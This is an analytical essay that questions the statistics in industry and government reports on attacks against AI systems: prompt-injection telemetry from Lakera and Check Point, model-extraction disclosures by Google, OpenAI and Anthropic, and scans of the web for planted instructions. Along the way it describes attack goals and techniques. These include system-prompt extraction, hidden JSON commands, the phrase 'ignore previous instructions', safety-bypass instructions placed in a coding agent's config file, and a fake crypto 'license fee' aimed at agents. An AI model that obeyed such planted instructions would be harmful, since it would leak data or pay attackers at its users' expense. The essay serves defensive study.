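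In the original Gandalf game, players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Lakera's paper on that game, explains that the software labels an attack by whether the player got the password, not by what the player seemed to intend. Agent Breaker has ten imitation applications instead of one chatbot, and Lakera sets the player a goal for each. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, a paper by Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, describe them:

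| Application | Where the player puts the attack | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling coach | Chat | Obtain the system prompt |
| Shopping agent | Chat | Obtain the list of the agent's tools |
| Mental health chatbot | Chat | Make it swear |
| Company messenger | Chat | Send all staff an email in the CEO's name |
| Travel planner | Web page | Insert a phishing link |
| Desktop assistant | Description of a tool | Obtain personal data and the chat history |
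| Chatbot with a memory | Memory entry | Make it talk only about Winnie the Pooh |
| Investment adviser | Uploaded PDF | Get a good rating for a company called PonziCorp |
| Code reviewer | File of coding rules | Insert malicious code |
| Legal assistant | Court filing | Email a protected witness's details to an outsider |

The game scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 75 unlocks the next level. A public leaderboard rewards high totals. At the fifth and last level, every prompt must get past Lakera Guard, according to Lakera's account of the game's design. Some of the players' prompts are therefore traffic observed by Lakera Guard, but not production traffic.

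Lakera's designers chose these goals, so the mix of goals in the game provides no evidence of what attackers want from real companies. Mixing the two sources can change the total a great deal. Suppose that half of the attacks in Lakera's data came from the game (an invented figure). If 90% of the game attacks sought the system prompt, a total of 60% would mean that only 30% of production attacks did:

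0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

If 30% of the game attacks sought the system prompt, the same total would mean that 90% of production attacks did. The effect is much smaller if the game supplied only a tenth of the attacks:

| Attacks that came from the game (invented) | Game attacks seeking the system prompt (invented) | Production attacks seeking it, if the total is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 66% |
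| 10% | 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% |

Lakera could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the fraction of the attacks that came from the game, which is otherwise hard to guess. Bazinska and colleagues report that 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks in a closed trial before the game's launch. If Lakera Guard screened a million interactions a day and one in 1,000 was an attack (both figures are invented), it would record 30,000 production attacks in 30 days. If the game added as many attacks as the trial produced, it would account for 87% of the total. With a hypothetical five million interactions a day and one attack in 100, the game's share would be about 11%.

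The game may have lowered Lakera's 60% figure, because obtaining the system prompt is the goal in only one of its ten applications. If players divided their attempts evenly, 10% of game attacks would seek the system prompt. The game could then have supplied at most 44% of the data, because a larger fraction would bring the total below 60% even if every production attack sought the system prompt. But players probably don't divide their attempts evenly, since a hard goal takes more tries than an easy one. Players with other goals may also ask for the system prompt first, to find out what defenses the application has. The share in production could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

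The game can also affect the production figures indirectly, because Lakera uses players' attacks to improve Lakera Guard. In the original Gandalf, players tried to make a chatbot reveal a secret, which is close to system-prompt extraction. If Lakera Guard learned from more of these attacks than any other type, it may catch them more reliably, which would inflate their share of detected attacks. This effect is plausible, but Lakera hasn't shown that it happens.

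The share also depends on what Lakera counts as an attack. Lakera reports that attempts to get restricted content were the second-largest category, and that a "meaningful share" of attempts were exploratory probes, including requests with no obvious harmful intent. In an invented example where 60 of 100 recorded attacks sought the system prompt and 20 were such probes, leaving out the probes would raise the system-prompt share from 60% to 75%. Including them is defensible because attackers may test a system before trying to exploit it, but people who are confused about how a chatbot works also send such requests.

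### Whether indirect attacks succeed in fewer attempts

Lakera's other main finding is that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts to succeed than direct ones. Mateo Rojas-Carulla, a co-author of Bazinska's who heads research on AI agent security at Check Point, said that indirect attacks also had broader impact (Underhill, 2025, *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*). To count attempts before a success, an analyst needs to know which attempts came from the same person, what that person wanted, and which attempt achieved it.

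This is difficult with production traffic. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page may never learn whether it worked. The filter's vendor sees the page only when a customer's agent opens it, and can't tell how many earlier versions the attacker tried. In the game, the player's goal is known and the software scores every attempt. Lakera's finding therefore probably relies heavily on the game, although Lakera doesn't explain in the article or on the download page how it counted attempts or successes.

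If it does, the comparison has a problem, because the direct and indirect applications have different goals. Under Bazinska and colleagues' scoring rules, a player reaches 75 points against the cycling coach only when the answer reproduces about 78% of the system prompt's words in the right order. Against the travel planner, a single phishing link anywhere in the itinerary earns full marks. Players may need fewer attempts against the travel planner because the goal is easier, even if hiding an attack in a web page gives no advantage.

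Lakera says the pattern appeared across multiple attacker intents, which partly answers this objection. A full answer would require players to pursue the same goal by both routes, but the game gives each application one goal and one route. Players also see a score after every attempt and can adjust the hidden text, whereas someone attacking a stranger's agent through a web page often gets no feedback. Lakera's explanation, that early filters are less effective against instructions arriving in outside content, is plausible. Its evidence is much stronger on how easily players beat these applications than on how often such attacks succeed against companies.

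### Check Point's fivefold rise

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) reports that detections of long malicious payloads, the text that its filter flags, rose about fivefold among its customers between March and May. The detection rate for short payloads stayed broadly stable. Because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents, web pages or agents' tools, Check Point read the rise as consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat. The accompanying summary states more firmly that indirect prompt injection is on the rise.

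The summary also gives the detections a denominator. By May they were approaching 1% of observed prompts, which implies about 0.2% in March. Read literally, this means that long malicious prompts made up almost 1% of all prompts. But the chart in the full report plots short and long payloads separately and labels each line a median detection rate, which suggests that the filter flagged almost 1% of the *long* prompts. These are different quantities, and on the literal reading the rate can go up just because prompts get longer:

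| Invented example | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, as a share of all prompts | 4% | 20% |
| Share of long prompts that the filter flags | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged long prompts, as a share of all prompts | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The last row rises fivefold even though long prompts are no more likely to be malicious in May than in March. Check Point Research reports that prompts came to include large blocks of outside content as agents became more common. A company whose agents read five times as much text would encounter five times as many attacks, so the rise would matter to that company, but it would not show that attackers had become more active.

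The median is also hard to interpret because the chart has no note on whether it is taken over customers, days or something else. If it is taken over customers, it can move when the mix of customers changes. For example, if five customers' filters flag 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 1% of long prompts, the median is 0.2%. If one of the customers at 0.1% leaves and a new one at 1% joins, the median rises to 1%, although the other four customers' rates are the same. With thousands of customers, one departure wouldn't matter, but a quarter in which many companies deployed their first agents might have a similar effect.

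### From long prompts to indirect injection

Even if long malicious prompts did become more common, many of them may not be indirect injections. Direct attacks can also be long, since attackers can write elaborate role-play scenarios or build up a request over many messages. Some indirect injections are short. In Agent Breaker, players hide attacks in a single memory entry or a tool description, and Check Point Research describes a test in which one malicious calendar invitation made an AI browser reveal saved passwords.

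Instructions that an agent reads from a file are not always an indirect injection. Check Point's report describes attackers who put instructions for bypassing safety rules into a configuration file that their own coding agent reads at the start of every session. The attacker here is the agent's user, not a third party targeting someone else's agent.

Most long attacks can be direct even if indirect attacks are much more likely to be long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of all attacks are indirect, and that 80% of indirect attacks are long but only 10% of direct ones are. Out of 1,000 attacks, 40 of the 50 indirect ones would be long, as would 95 of the 950 direct ones, so about 70% of the long attacks would be direct. Check Point's inference therefore depends on how common each type is among all attacks, which is part of what the company wanted to find out.

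Check Point may have had a more direct measure available. According to its documentation, an application can mark each message it sends to the filter as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and the exported logs record which message triggered a detection. An analyst could compare the number of detections in text that tools returned, such as web pages, with the number in what users typed. The split would be imperfect, because some applications paste documents into the user's message and some customers don't store their prompts. It would still match the definition of indirect injection much more closely than length does.

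### How false alarms could produce the same rise

The fivefold rise might also come from harmless text. Suppose that 0.1% of prompts are malicious in both months and that the filter catches all of them, while its false alarms increase:

| Invented example | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, all caught | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Prompts flagged | 0.2% | 1.0% |

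The filter's flag rate rises fivefold to 1%, as in Check Point's report, even though there are no additional attacks. This is a hypothetical example, not a finding about Check Point's filter.

A ninefold increase in false alarms may seem unlikely for a product that a company maintains with care, but longer text could cause one. The filter divides long inputs into chunks, as Check Point mentions without giving details. If it wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 1,000, and its errors on different chunks are independent, a harmless prompt of one chunk has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. A harmless prompt of nine chunks has a chance of

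1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.9%

These are the two false-alarm rates in the table. The calculation assumes that one flagged chunk flags the whole prompt. Some Check Point customers use a second stage that reviews requests, which might remove many of these false alarms.

New customers are another possible source. Check Point advises customers to start by logging detections without blocking anything, and to tune the filter on about 6,000 representative examples to reduce false alarms. If many companies connected agents that spring, more of the traffic would have come from applications whose filters nobody had tuned yet. Check Point also updates the detector's underlying models every day for customers of the online service, so their prompts went through a different filter in May than in March.

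The stable rate for short payloads supports Check Point, because an update that made the filter more likely to flag any text should have raised detections of short payloads too. But it doesn't rule out an error specific to long text, like the one in the chunk example. Google's web scans provide outside evidence of real growth, but they show a 32% rise, which is much smaller than a fivefold one. Web pages differ from customers' prompts, though, and agents could have encountered far more injections just by reading more pages.

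Checking a sample of flagged prompts by hand would show which explanation fits. In the false-alarm example, somebody who read 100 flagged long prompts from each month would find about 50 real attacks in the March sample and 10 in the May sample. If the rise came entirely from new attacks, the share of real attacks among flagged prompts would go up instead.

### Two reports with overlapping data

Lakera and Check Point both report that system-prompt extraction was attackers' most common goal in late 2025, but the two reports are not independent confirmation because they rest on the same data. Check Point Research credits the finding to Check Point's own AI security researchers and links to Lakera's article about the Q4 data.

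The fivefold rise is new, but it probably comes at least partly from the same filter. Check Point credits the figure to "Check Point AI Security", and its German-language slides identify AI Guardrails as the former Lakera Guard. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reported the plan to combine Lakera's technology with Check Point's existing systems. By March 2026 the combined product line also monitored employees' use of AI tools and tested customers' applications by attacking them, according to a press release in TechIntelPro's *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure Agentic Enterprise* (2026).

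Check Point's telemetry may therefore be broader than Lakera's was, which makes it hard to infer a trend from the two reports. If the total number of prompts includes those that employees type into outside chatbots, many of them would not be expected to contain an injection, and the malicious share will look smaller than it is for companies' own applications. If the data include Check Point's test attacks on its customers, the share will look larger. The figure avoids both problems if it comes from AI Guardrails alone and excludes tests, but readers can't check this.

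### What filter vendors can see that others can't

Filter vendors have a good argument for publishing their data despite these problems. An attack on a bank's internal assistant leaves no trace in a web archive, and the bank is unlikely to report a failed attempt to a public database. The bank and the model's developer may both log the attack, but the bank sees only attacks on its own applications, and the developer sees only traffic to its own models. Check Point's filter works with any model, including one that a company runs itself. Check Point's analysts can therefore notice when the same unusual wording reaches unrelated companies that use different models, possibly before any of those companies recognizes it as an attack.

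Seeing new attacks early is useful even when the percentages are unreliable, because a defender can test an application against an attack and fix what breaks without knowing how common the attack is. Check Point says its attack database grows by roughly 100,000 entries a day, which helps it update the filter daily. The database also draws on public sources, research and the company's own testers, so this number isn't a count of attacks on customers.

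One prompt from production is enough to show that a kind of attack exists, and Lakera's article gives useful examples. One starts with a reference in English to step 5 of an internal security checklist, followed by a request in Arabic for the system's configuration. Another has a command to display system details hidden in a block of JSON, a common data format that a simple filter might treat as harmless settings.

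The article combines production and game data, so it is not certain who wrote even these examples. A player's prompt shows that somebody thought of the technique, but not that anyone has tried it on a real company. Another of Lakera's examples is framed as task 3 of a course called "Cybersec225" and asks the model to simulate extracting its instructions for educational purposes. The writer could be an attacker using a cover story, a player trying out an idea, or a student doing homework.

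## Attacks that model developers report on their own models

### What a developer can see

Filters record almost nothing about model extraction, so most public figures on it come from the companies whose models are the targets. A developer that sells access to a model has records of every account, including how the customer paid, what the customer asked and which internet addresses the queries came from. It can also compare accounts. For example, Anthropic describes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic treats this prompt as extraction when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

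Developers can also use these records to identify who is responsible. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, a shift that no filter vendor or web archive could have recorded.

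A developer sees only the queries to its own models. If someone splits a million questions evenly between Claude and Gemini, each company's logs contain half a million, and neither company can work out the total alone. A developer also can't track its models' answers once customers have them. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone who later obtained the examples could train another model on them without querying OpenAI's models.

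With an open-weight model, the developer may have no records, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and collect its answers. API logs also don't record theft of the model itself. Google reported in September 2026 that more intruders were targeting companies' own AI models and research, according to *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia. At one healthcare organization, intruders stole AI models along with drug research and demanded a ransom.

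### Three disclosures in February 2026

Google published its report on February 12, the day OpenAI sent a memo on the same subject to Congress, and Anthropic followed on February 23.

In the campaign against Gemini's reasoning, the attackers told the model that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the user's. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google's systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning. It doesn't date the campaign or name the attackers. It also says that private companies around the world and researchers made "frequent" extraction attempts, but it doesn't say how many.

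Google said it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups, meaning the groups it tracks, many of which work for governments. The same report describes groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia that used Gemini to research victims and write code, but Google treats this as misuse of a model, not as an attack on one. A government could still have been behind some of the private companies, since Google would count the connection only if it knew about it.

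Anthropic breaks its total down by company:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding and data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Developers use this kind of text to train reasoning models. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as the reward when training a model by trial and error.

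In its memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other US developers, according to a Reuters report in The News. Just Security reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers systematically. OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

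### Why the counts can't be ranked

Lawfare cited Google's 100,000 queries alongside Anthropic's 16 million exchanges and gave no number for OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is 160 times Google's, so a reader might conclude that Claude faces far more extraction than Gemini.

However, Google's figure covers one campaign, while Anthropic's is the sum of three. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are one and a half times Google's figure, and MiniMax's 13 million are 130 times Google's figure. Google chose its campaign as a case study and described other campaigns as frequent, but gave no total for them. If there were 200 more of the same size, the total for Gemini would be higher than Anthropic's.

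The speed of detection also affects how many prompts a developer records. A developer that blocks a campaign after a day will record fewer than one that takes six months to notice, so a low count can reflect good defenses. Google says it recognized the Gemini campaign as it happened, but neither company says how long its campaigns lasted.

Neither company defines its unit, though a prompt and an exchange sound nearly the same. One exchange might be a one-word grade or a long piece of code. Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, would account for differences in length but not in how useful the text is for training.

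Neither company reports its total traffic. Suppose that Claude handled 20 billion exchanges during the three campaigns and Gemini handled 50 million prompts during its one campaign (both figures are invented). Extraction would then make up 0.08% of Claude's traffic and 0.2% of Gemini's, so the developer with the smaller count would have the higher rate.

Google's next figures show how easily new data could have changed a ranking. According to ITmedia, Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, includes one attack on Google's models that used more than 100 million prompts, about six times Anthropic's total. The attackers spread the prompts over thousands of stolen or fraudulent logins and used proxies, intermediary servers that hide where a query comes from.

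That attack was also 1,000 times the size of the one in February, but extraction overall may not have grown that much. Google picked one example for each report, and the larger campaign may have started before the first report came out. Google says extraction attacks on its models grew in scale and sophistication during 2026, which is plausible. Readers could check this if each report gave the number of campaigns detected and their total prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group continued the series in November with *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

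### Whether these cases stand for other developers

All three companies suggest that others face the same problem. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) predicts that other businesses with AI models will likely face extraction "in the near future". John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told NBC News that Google would be "the canary in the coal mine for far more incidents". ARY News' *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (2026) repeats his remark.

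Google argues that every company that sells access to a model is exposed to extraction, because the attack requires only ordinary access. For example, a competitor might copy a model that a company had tuned for financial analysis. This is a good argument that the attack is possible elsewhere, but it is little help in estimating how often it happens, because an attacker also needs a reason to choose a particular model. MiniMax switched to the newest Claude within a day, which suggests that those who copy general-purpose models choose the best one available. The developer of a mediocre general-purpose model may therefore see hardly any extraction. A financial model may attract a few direct competitors who have no interest in Gemini, and they would not appear in Google's logs.

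Anthropic writes that the threat extends "beyond any single company or region". It has better evidence for this than Google offers, because it says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors and behavior on their own platforms. It does not name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they saw. The partners' reports support the claim that other developers face extraction too, but they do not show how much.

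Anthropic's account also gives a reason not to apply its mix of targets to other developers. Anthropic says each campaign targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. If attackers choose each model for its strengths, other developers will see a different mix. The Gemini campaign, for example, targeted reasoning in languages other than English.

The number of fraudulent accounts also depends on Anthropic's rules. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer has to hide its identity to use Claude. A company that sold to Chinese customers might face just as much copying but find far fewer fraudulent accounts.

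OpenAI said DeepSeek had also targeted "other US frontier labs", but OpenAI's logs don't contain queries to those labs' models, so that part of the accusation needs evidence from elsewhere. Eleven days later, Anthropic provided some when it named DeepSeek too. The case is stronger when two developers identify the same company from separate logs, as long as neither relied on the other's identification. Outsiders can't be sure that neither did, because developers share information about suspicious accounts.

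The companies also differ on who is responsible. Google describes private companies and researchers around the world, whereas Anthropic names three Chinese companies and OpenAI's memo concentrates on DeepSeek. Gemini may attract a wider range of attackers, or each company may have selected different cases to publish. Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that extraction strengthens the case for them, which gives it a reason to feature Chinese companies. Its evidence could still be correct, but this is a reason not to treat the three companies it names as a representative sample of attackers.

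### Whether the US government's advisory is independent

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

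CNN wrote that the advisory "puts more evidence behind" the earlier accusations, in a story WHDH ran as *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), wrote more cautiously that the advisory contained more details. Its passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models the companies used and the skills they wanted, but cite no source except for DeepSeek's published training costs, so readers can't tell which facts came from developers' logs and which from the agencies' own intelligence.

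Some of the details in the agencies' advisory probably came from the developers. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", and all three companies it named are among the agencies' six. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarizes the advisory and lists agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision among the skills that Moonshot wanted. Anthropic's February list for Moonshot has the same three items in the same order. The agencies' overall total isn't a second measurement either, as Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be enough on their own to justify "millions", and at a hypothetical average of 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 16 billion tokens.

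Other details are harder to trace to the February disclosures. The agencies name three more companies and describe the use of Claude Fable 5 to train Moonshot's Kimi-K3. They also connect particular American models with the Chinese models trained on them. A developer can't observe those connections directly in the queries it receives, although it can infer some of them from timing. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. If Moonshot ran its own copy, OpenAI would have no logs, and the agencies must have learned about it in some other way. If Moonshot used a copy hosted by a cloud company, the evidence could have come from that company's records.

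At least one date in the advisory is wrong or very loosely worded. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. Most of the listed models also came out after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The discrepancy makes the model lists weaker evidence than their precision suggests, though it doesn't undermine the central accusation.

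The advisory therefore adds new allegations and the agencies' endorsement of older ones. The agencies may well have checked the developers' evidence against secret intelligence, but unless they say so, a reader who counts Anthropic's report and the advisory as two separate findings about Moonshot may be counting the same logs twice.

Published Chinese documents are a more clearly independent source. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for the November investigation that NDTV carried. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper supports the claim that Alibaba trained on American models' answers, and it doesn't depend on any developer's logs.

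The documents also reveal users whom the developers didn't name in their February accusations. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for groups of AI agents. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained defense systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Documents like these have their own bias, because people who publish their methods are probably not trying very hard to hide them. They are good evidence that the practice is widespread in China, but not of how much of it goes through fraudulent accounts.

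### Where ordinary use ends

The techniques for copying a model, known as distillation, also have harmless uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes these techniques in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Attackers may ask a model to explain its reasoning on hard science problems, to criticize another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. Teachers and software testers make the same requests, so the Forum calls detection "a significant technical challenge". It distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation largely by whether the copying was permitted.

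Whether an activity counts as extraction can therefore depend on a contract that the queries themselves don't reveal:

| Activity | Is it an extraction attack? |
|---|---|
| A customer distills a model through Google Cloud's own distillation service | No, because Google offers this |
| A company trains a model on Gemini's answers without permission | Yes, under Google's terms |
| A company trains a model on the answers of an open model with a permissive license | No |
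| A company has Claude grade its own chatbot's answers | Possibly, if it uses the grades to train a competing model |
| A programmer in China buys access to Claude from a reseller to write code | No, but it breaks Anthropic's regional rules |

The number of attacks can also change when a developer rewrites its terms, even if users behave the same way. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict this unless the company gives permission. A company that dropped the restriction would have no extraction attacks of this kind to report.

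Since a developer usually can't see what customers do with the answers, it has to infer their purpose from patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies recommend looking for signs such as activity around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. A retailer that uses a model to classify ten million product reviews might show the first two signs, and its prompts would be highly repetitive, which Anthropic lists as a hallmark of extraction. Payment records and internet addresses help distinguish such a customer from one that is copying the model, but someone at the company must still decide how much evidence is enough.

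These signs also reveal large campaigns much better than small ones. The 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected would hardly stand out in the logs of a popular model. Developers' reports will therefore tend to exaggerate the typical size of an extraction attempt and leave out many of the people who make one.

Resellers make this harder to judge. Both Anthropic and the agencies describe proxy services that resell access to American models. Anthropic presents these services as a route for Chinese labs, although it acknowledges that one network mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Anthropic misreads the market, because the resellers operate openly and sell access to ordinary Chinese developers, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. If ChinaTalk is right, the 20,000 fraudulent accounts in the network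 Anthropic described are a poor measure of how much extraction passed through it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated extraction from other requests when it counted 16 million exchanges. The two can also be hard to separate within a single company's traffic. The agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to develop its own software. This could break Anthropic's access rules, but it is different from training a model on Claude's answers. A total that included both would overstate extraction.

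According to NDTV, some Chinese developers have also asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of training data begins.

### The Chinese defense and the dispute over importance

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

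The ministry is right that the technique is common. The US agencies call it legitimate and useful, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. But the American complaint is mainly about access gained through false accounts and in breach of the developers' terms, and calling the technique neutral doesn't address that.

The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard. In July it said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and if their licenses allow distillation, the American companies had permission. Whether this is a double standard depends on whether one thinks that permission is what matters or that all developers should be free to learn from each other's models.

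The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies go further than the official, inferring from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development.

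The number of answers a company collects is weak evidence for that conclusion. The company may discard most of them, and a few thousand well-chosen answers may help more than millions of repetitive ones. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. The Chinese companies could run this test on their own models, but American developers can't run it using only their logs, even complete ones.

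## Scans of the public web for planted instructions

Anyone can search public web pages for indirect prompt injections, whereas outsiders can't search the logs of a filter vendor or a model developer. Three teams published such searches in 2026. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both used Common Crawl. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's telemetry. The three teams disagree about how serious these attacks are.

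### From 1.2 billion pages to 285 hosts

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of Common Crawl's collection for October 2025. To build their search list, they took phrases from research papers, security blogs and published demonstrations, then swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions". The resulting list had 3,963 phrases, and they found matches on 999 hosts.

Many of the matching passages only discuss prompt injection, so two reviewers checked whether the text was an instruction to an AI system, judging near-identical passages as a group. They accepted every match in HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display) because the phrases have no normal use there. They confirmed 43% of the 27,860 matches.

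| Unit | With a confirmed injection | Searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 9,676 | 1.2 billion | about 8 per million |
| Hosts | 285 | 24.8 million | about 11 per million |

The two rates are similar because an affected host had 34 affected pages on average, not far below the 48 pages the team searched per host.

An AI agent that opened 10,000 random pages a day from this archive would encounter an injection about every 12 days. The team found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should encounter fewer. An agent that reads job listings may encounter more, because injection rates were higher in those listings, even on some popular sites.

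### Seven times as many hosts from two more sources

Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links, sitemaps and feeds, so it can miss a server that nobody links to. Khodayari and colleagues therefore also searched for their phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines by scanning their addresses.

| Source | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
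| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three, without duplicates | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

The extra sources increased the number of pages by about a fifth but multiplied the number of hosts by seven. The three page counts add up to the total, so no page came from two sources. The host counts add up to 2,140, which is 98 more than the total, so at most 98 hosts appeared in more than one source.

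The larger host count doesn't mean a higher rate. The team retrieved only the Censys and Shodan records that matched a phrase, so these sources provide no total number of hosts to divide by, and dividing 2,042 by Common Crawl's 24.8 million hosts would be a mistake.

So small an overlap suggests that many affected hosts are in none of the three sources. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next. If Common Crawl and Censys were two independent catches with 98 hosts in common, the total would be

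285 × 1,700 / 98 ≈ 4,900 hosts

A smaller overlap would make the estimate larger. The estimate is very rough because Censys may mainly find servers that Common Crawl can't reach, in which case the two samples aren't independent. Both searches also used the same phrases, so the estimate leaves out hosts whose injections use other wording.

The number of hosts, 2,042, is also not a reliable count of separate decisions to plant an injection. Half of the hosts, 1,018, carry the same instruction to return a fixed phrase indefinitely. The team found a custom header called X-LLM on 1,017 hosts, so the instruction is almost certainly in that header on nearly all of the 1,018. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must come from Censys or Shodan. One hosting company or one piece of server software could account for all 1,018. The injections are also unevenly spread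 across hosts, with a single host holding 2,180, or 14% of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, each a group of texts that differ only in a few words, and found that 54 of them cover 95% of the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounts for 3,504 injections. Some of this repetition comes from the method, which searched for stock phrases. The method also partly explains why 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its current task, since that is what a stock phrase like "ignore previous instructions" means.

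Other injections use quite different wording. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site, found by the security company Zscaler, that pretends to offer a software library for programmers. Hidden text on the site gives AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. The text is written like ordinary documentation, so a phrase list could easily miss it.

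### Attacks and keep-out signs

Many of the injections are attempts by site owners to protect their content or to catch bots. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 4,093 as data protection, such as notices forbidding AI training on a page, and 3,096 as ways to identify AI bots. One job advertisement tells any AI writing an application to begin it with "I AM A BOT".

The offensive labels were system disruption (8,894 injections), reputation manipulation (1,521) and data theft (13). Another 2,632 injections had no clear purpose. Across all categories, the labels add up to 20,249, or 132% of the number of injections, because one text can have several.

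The offensive and defensive labels overlap heavily. System disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts must have both. One notice, for example, tells AI systems to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. The owner is protecting the site by sabotaging the scraper. Whether this counts as an attack depends on whose side one takes, and the answer changes the total by thousands.

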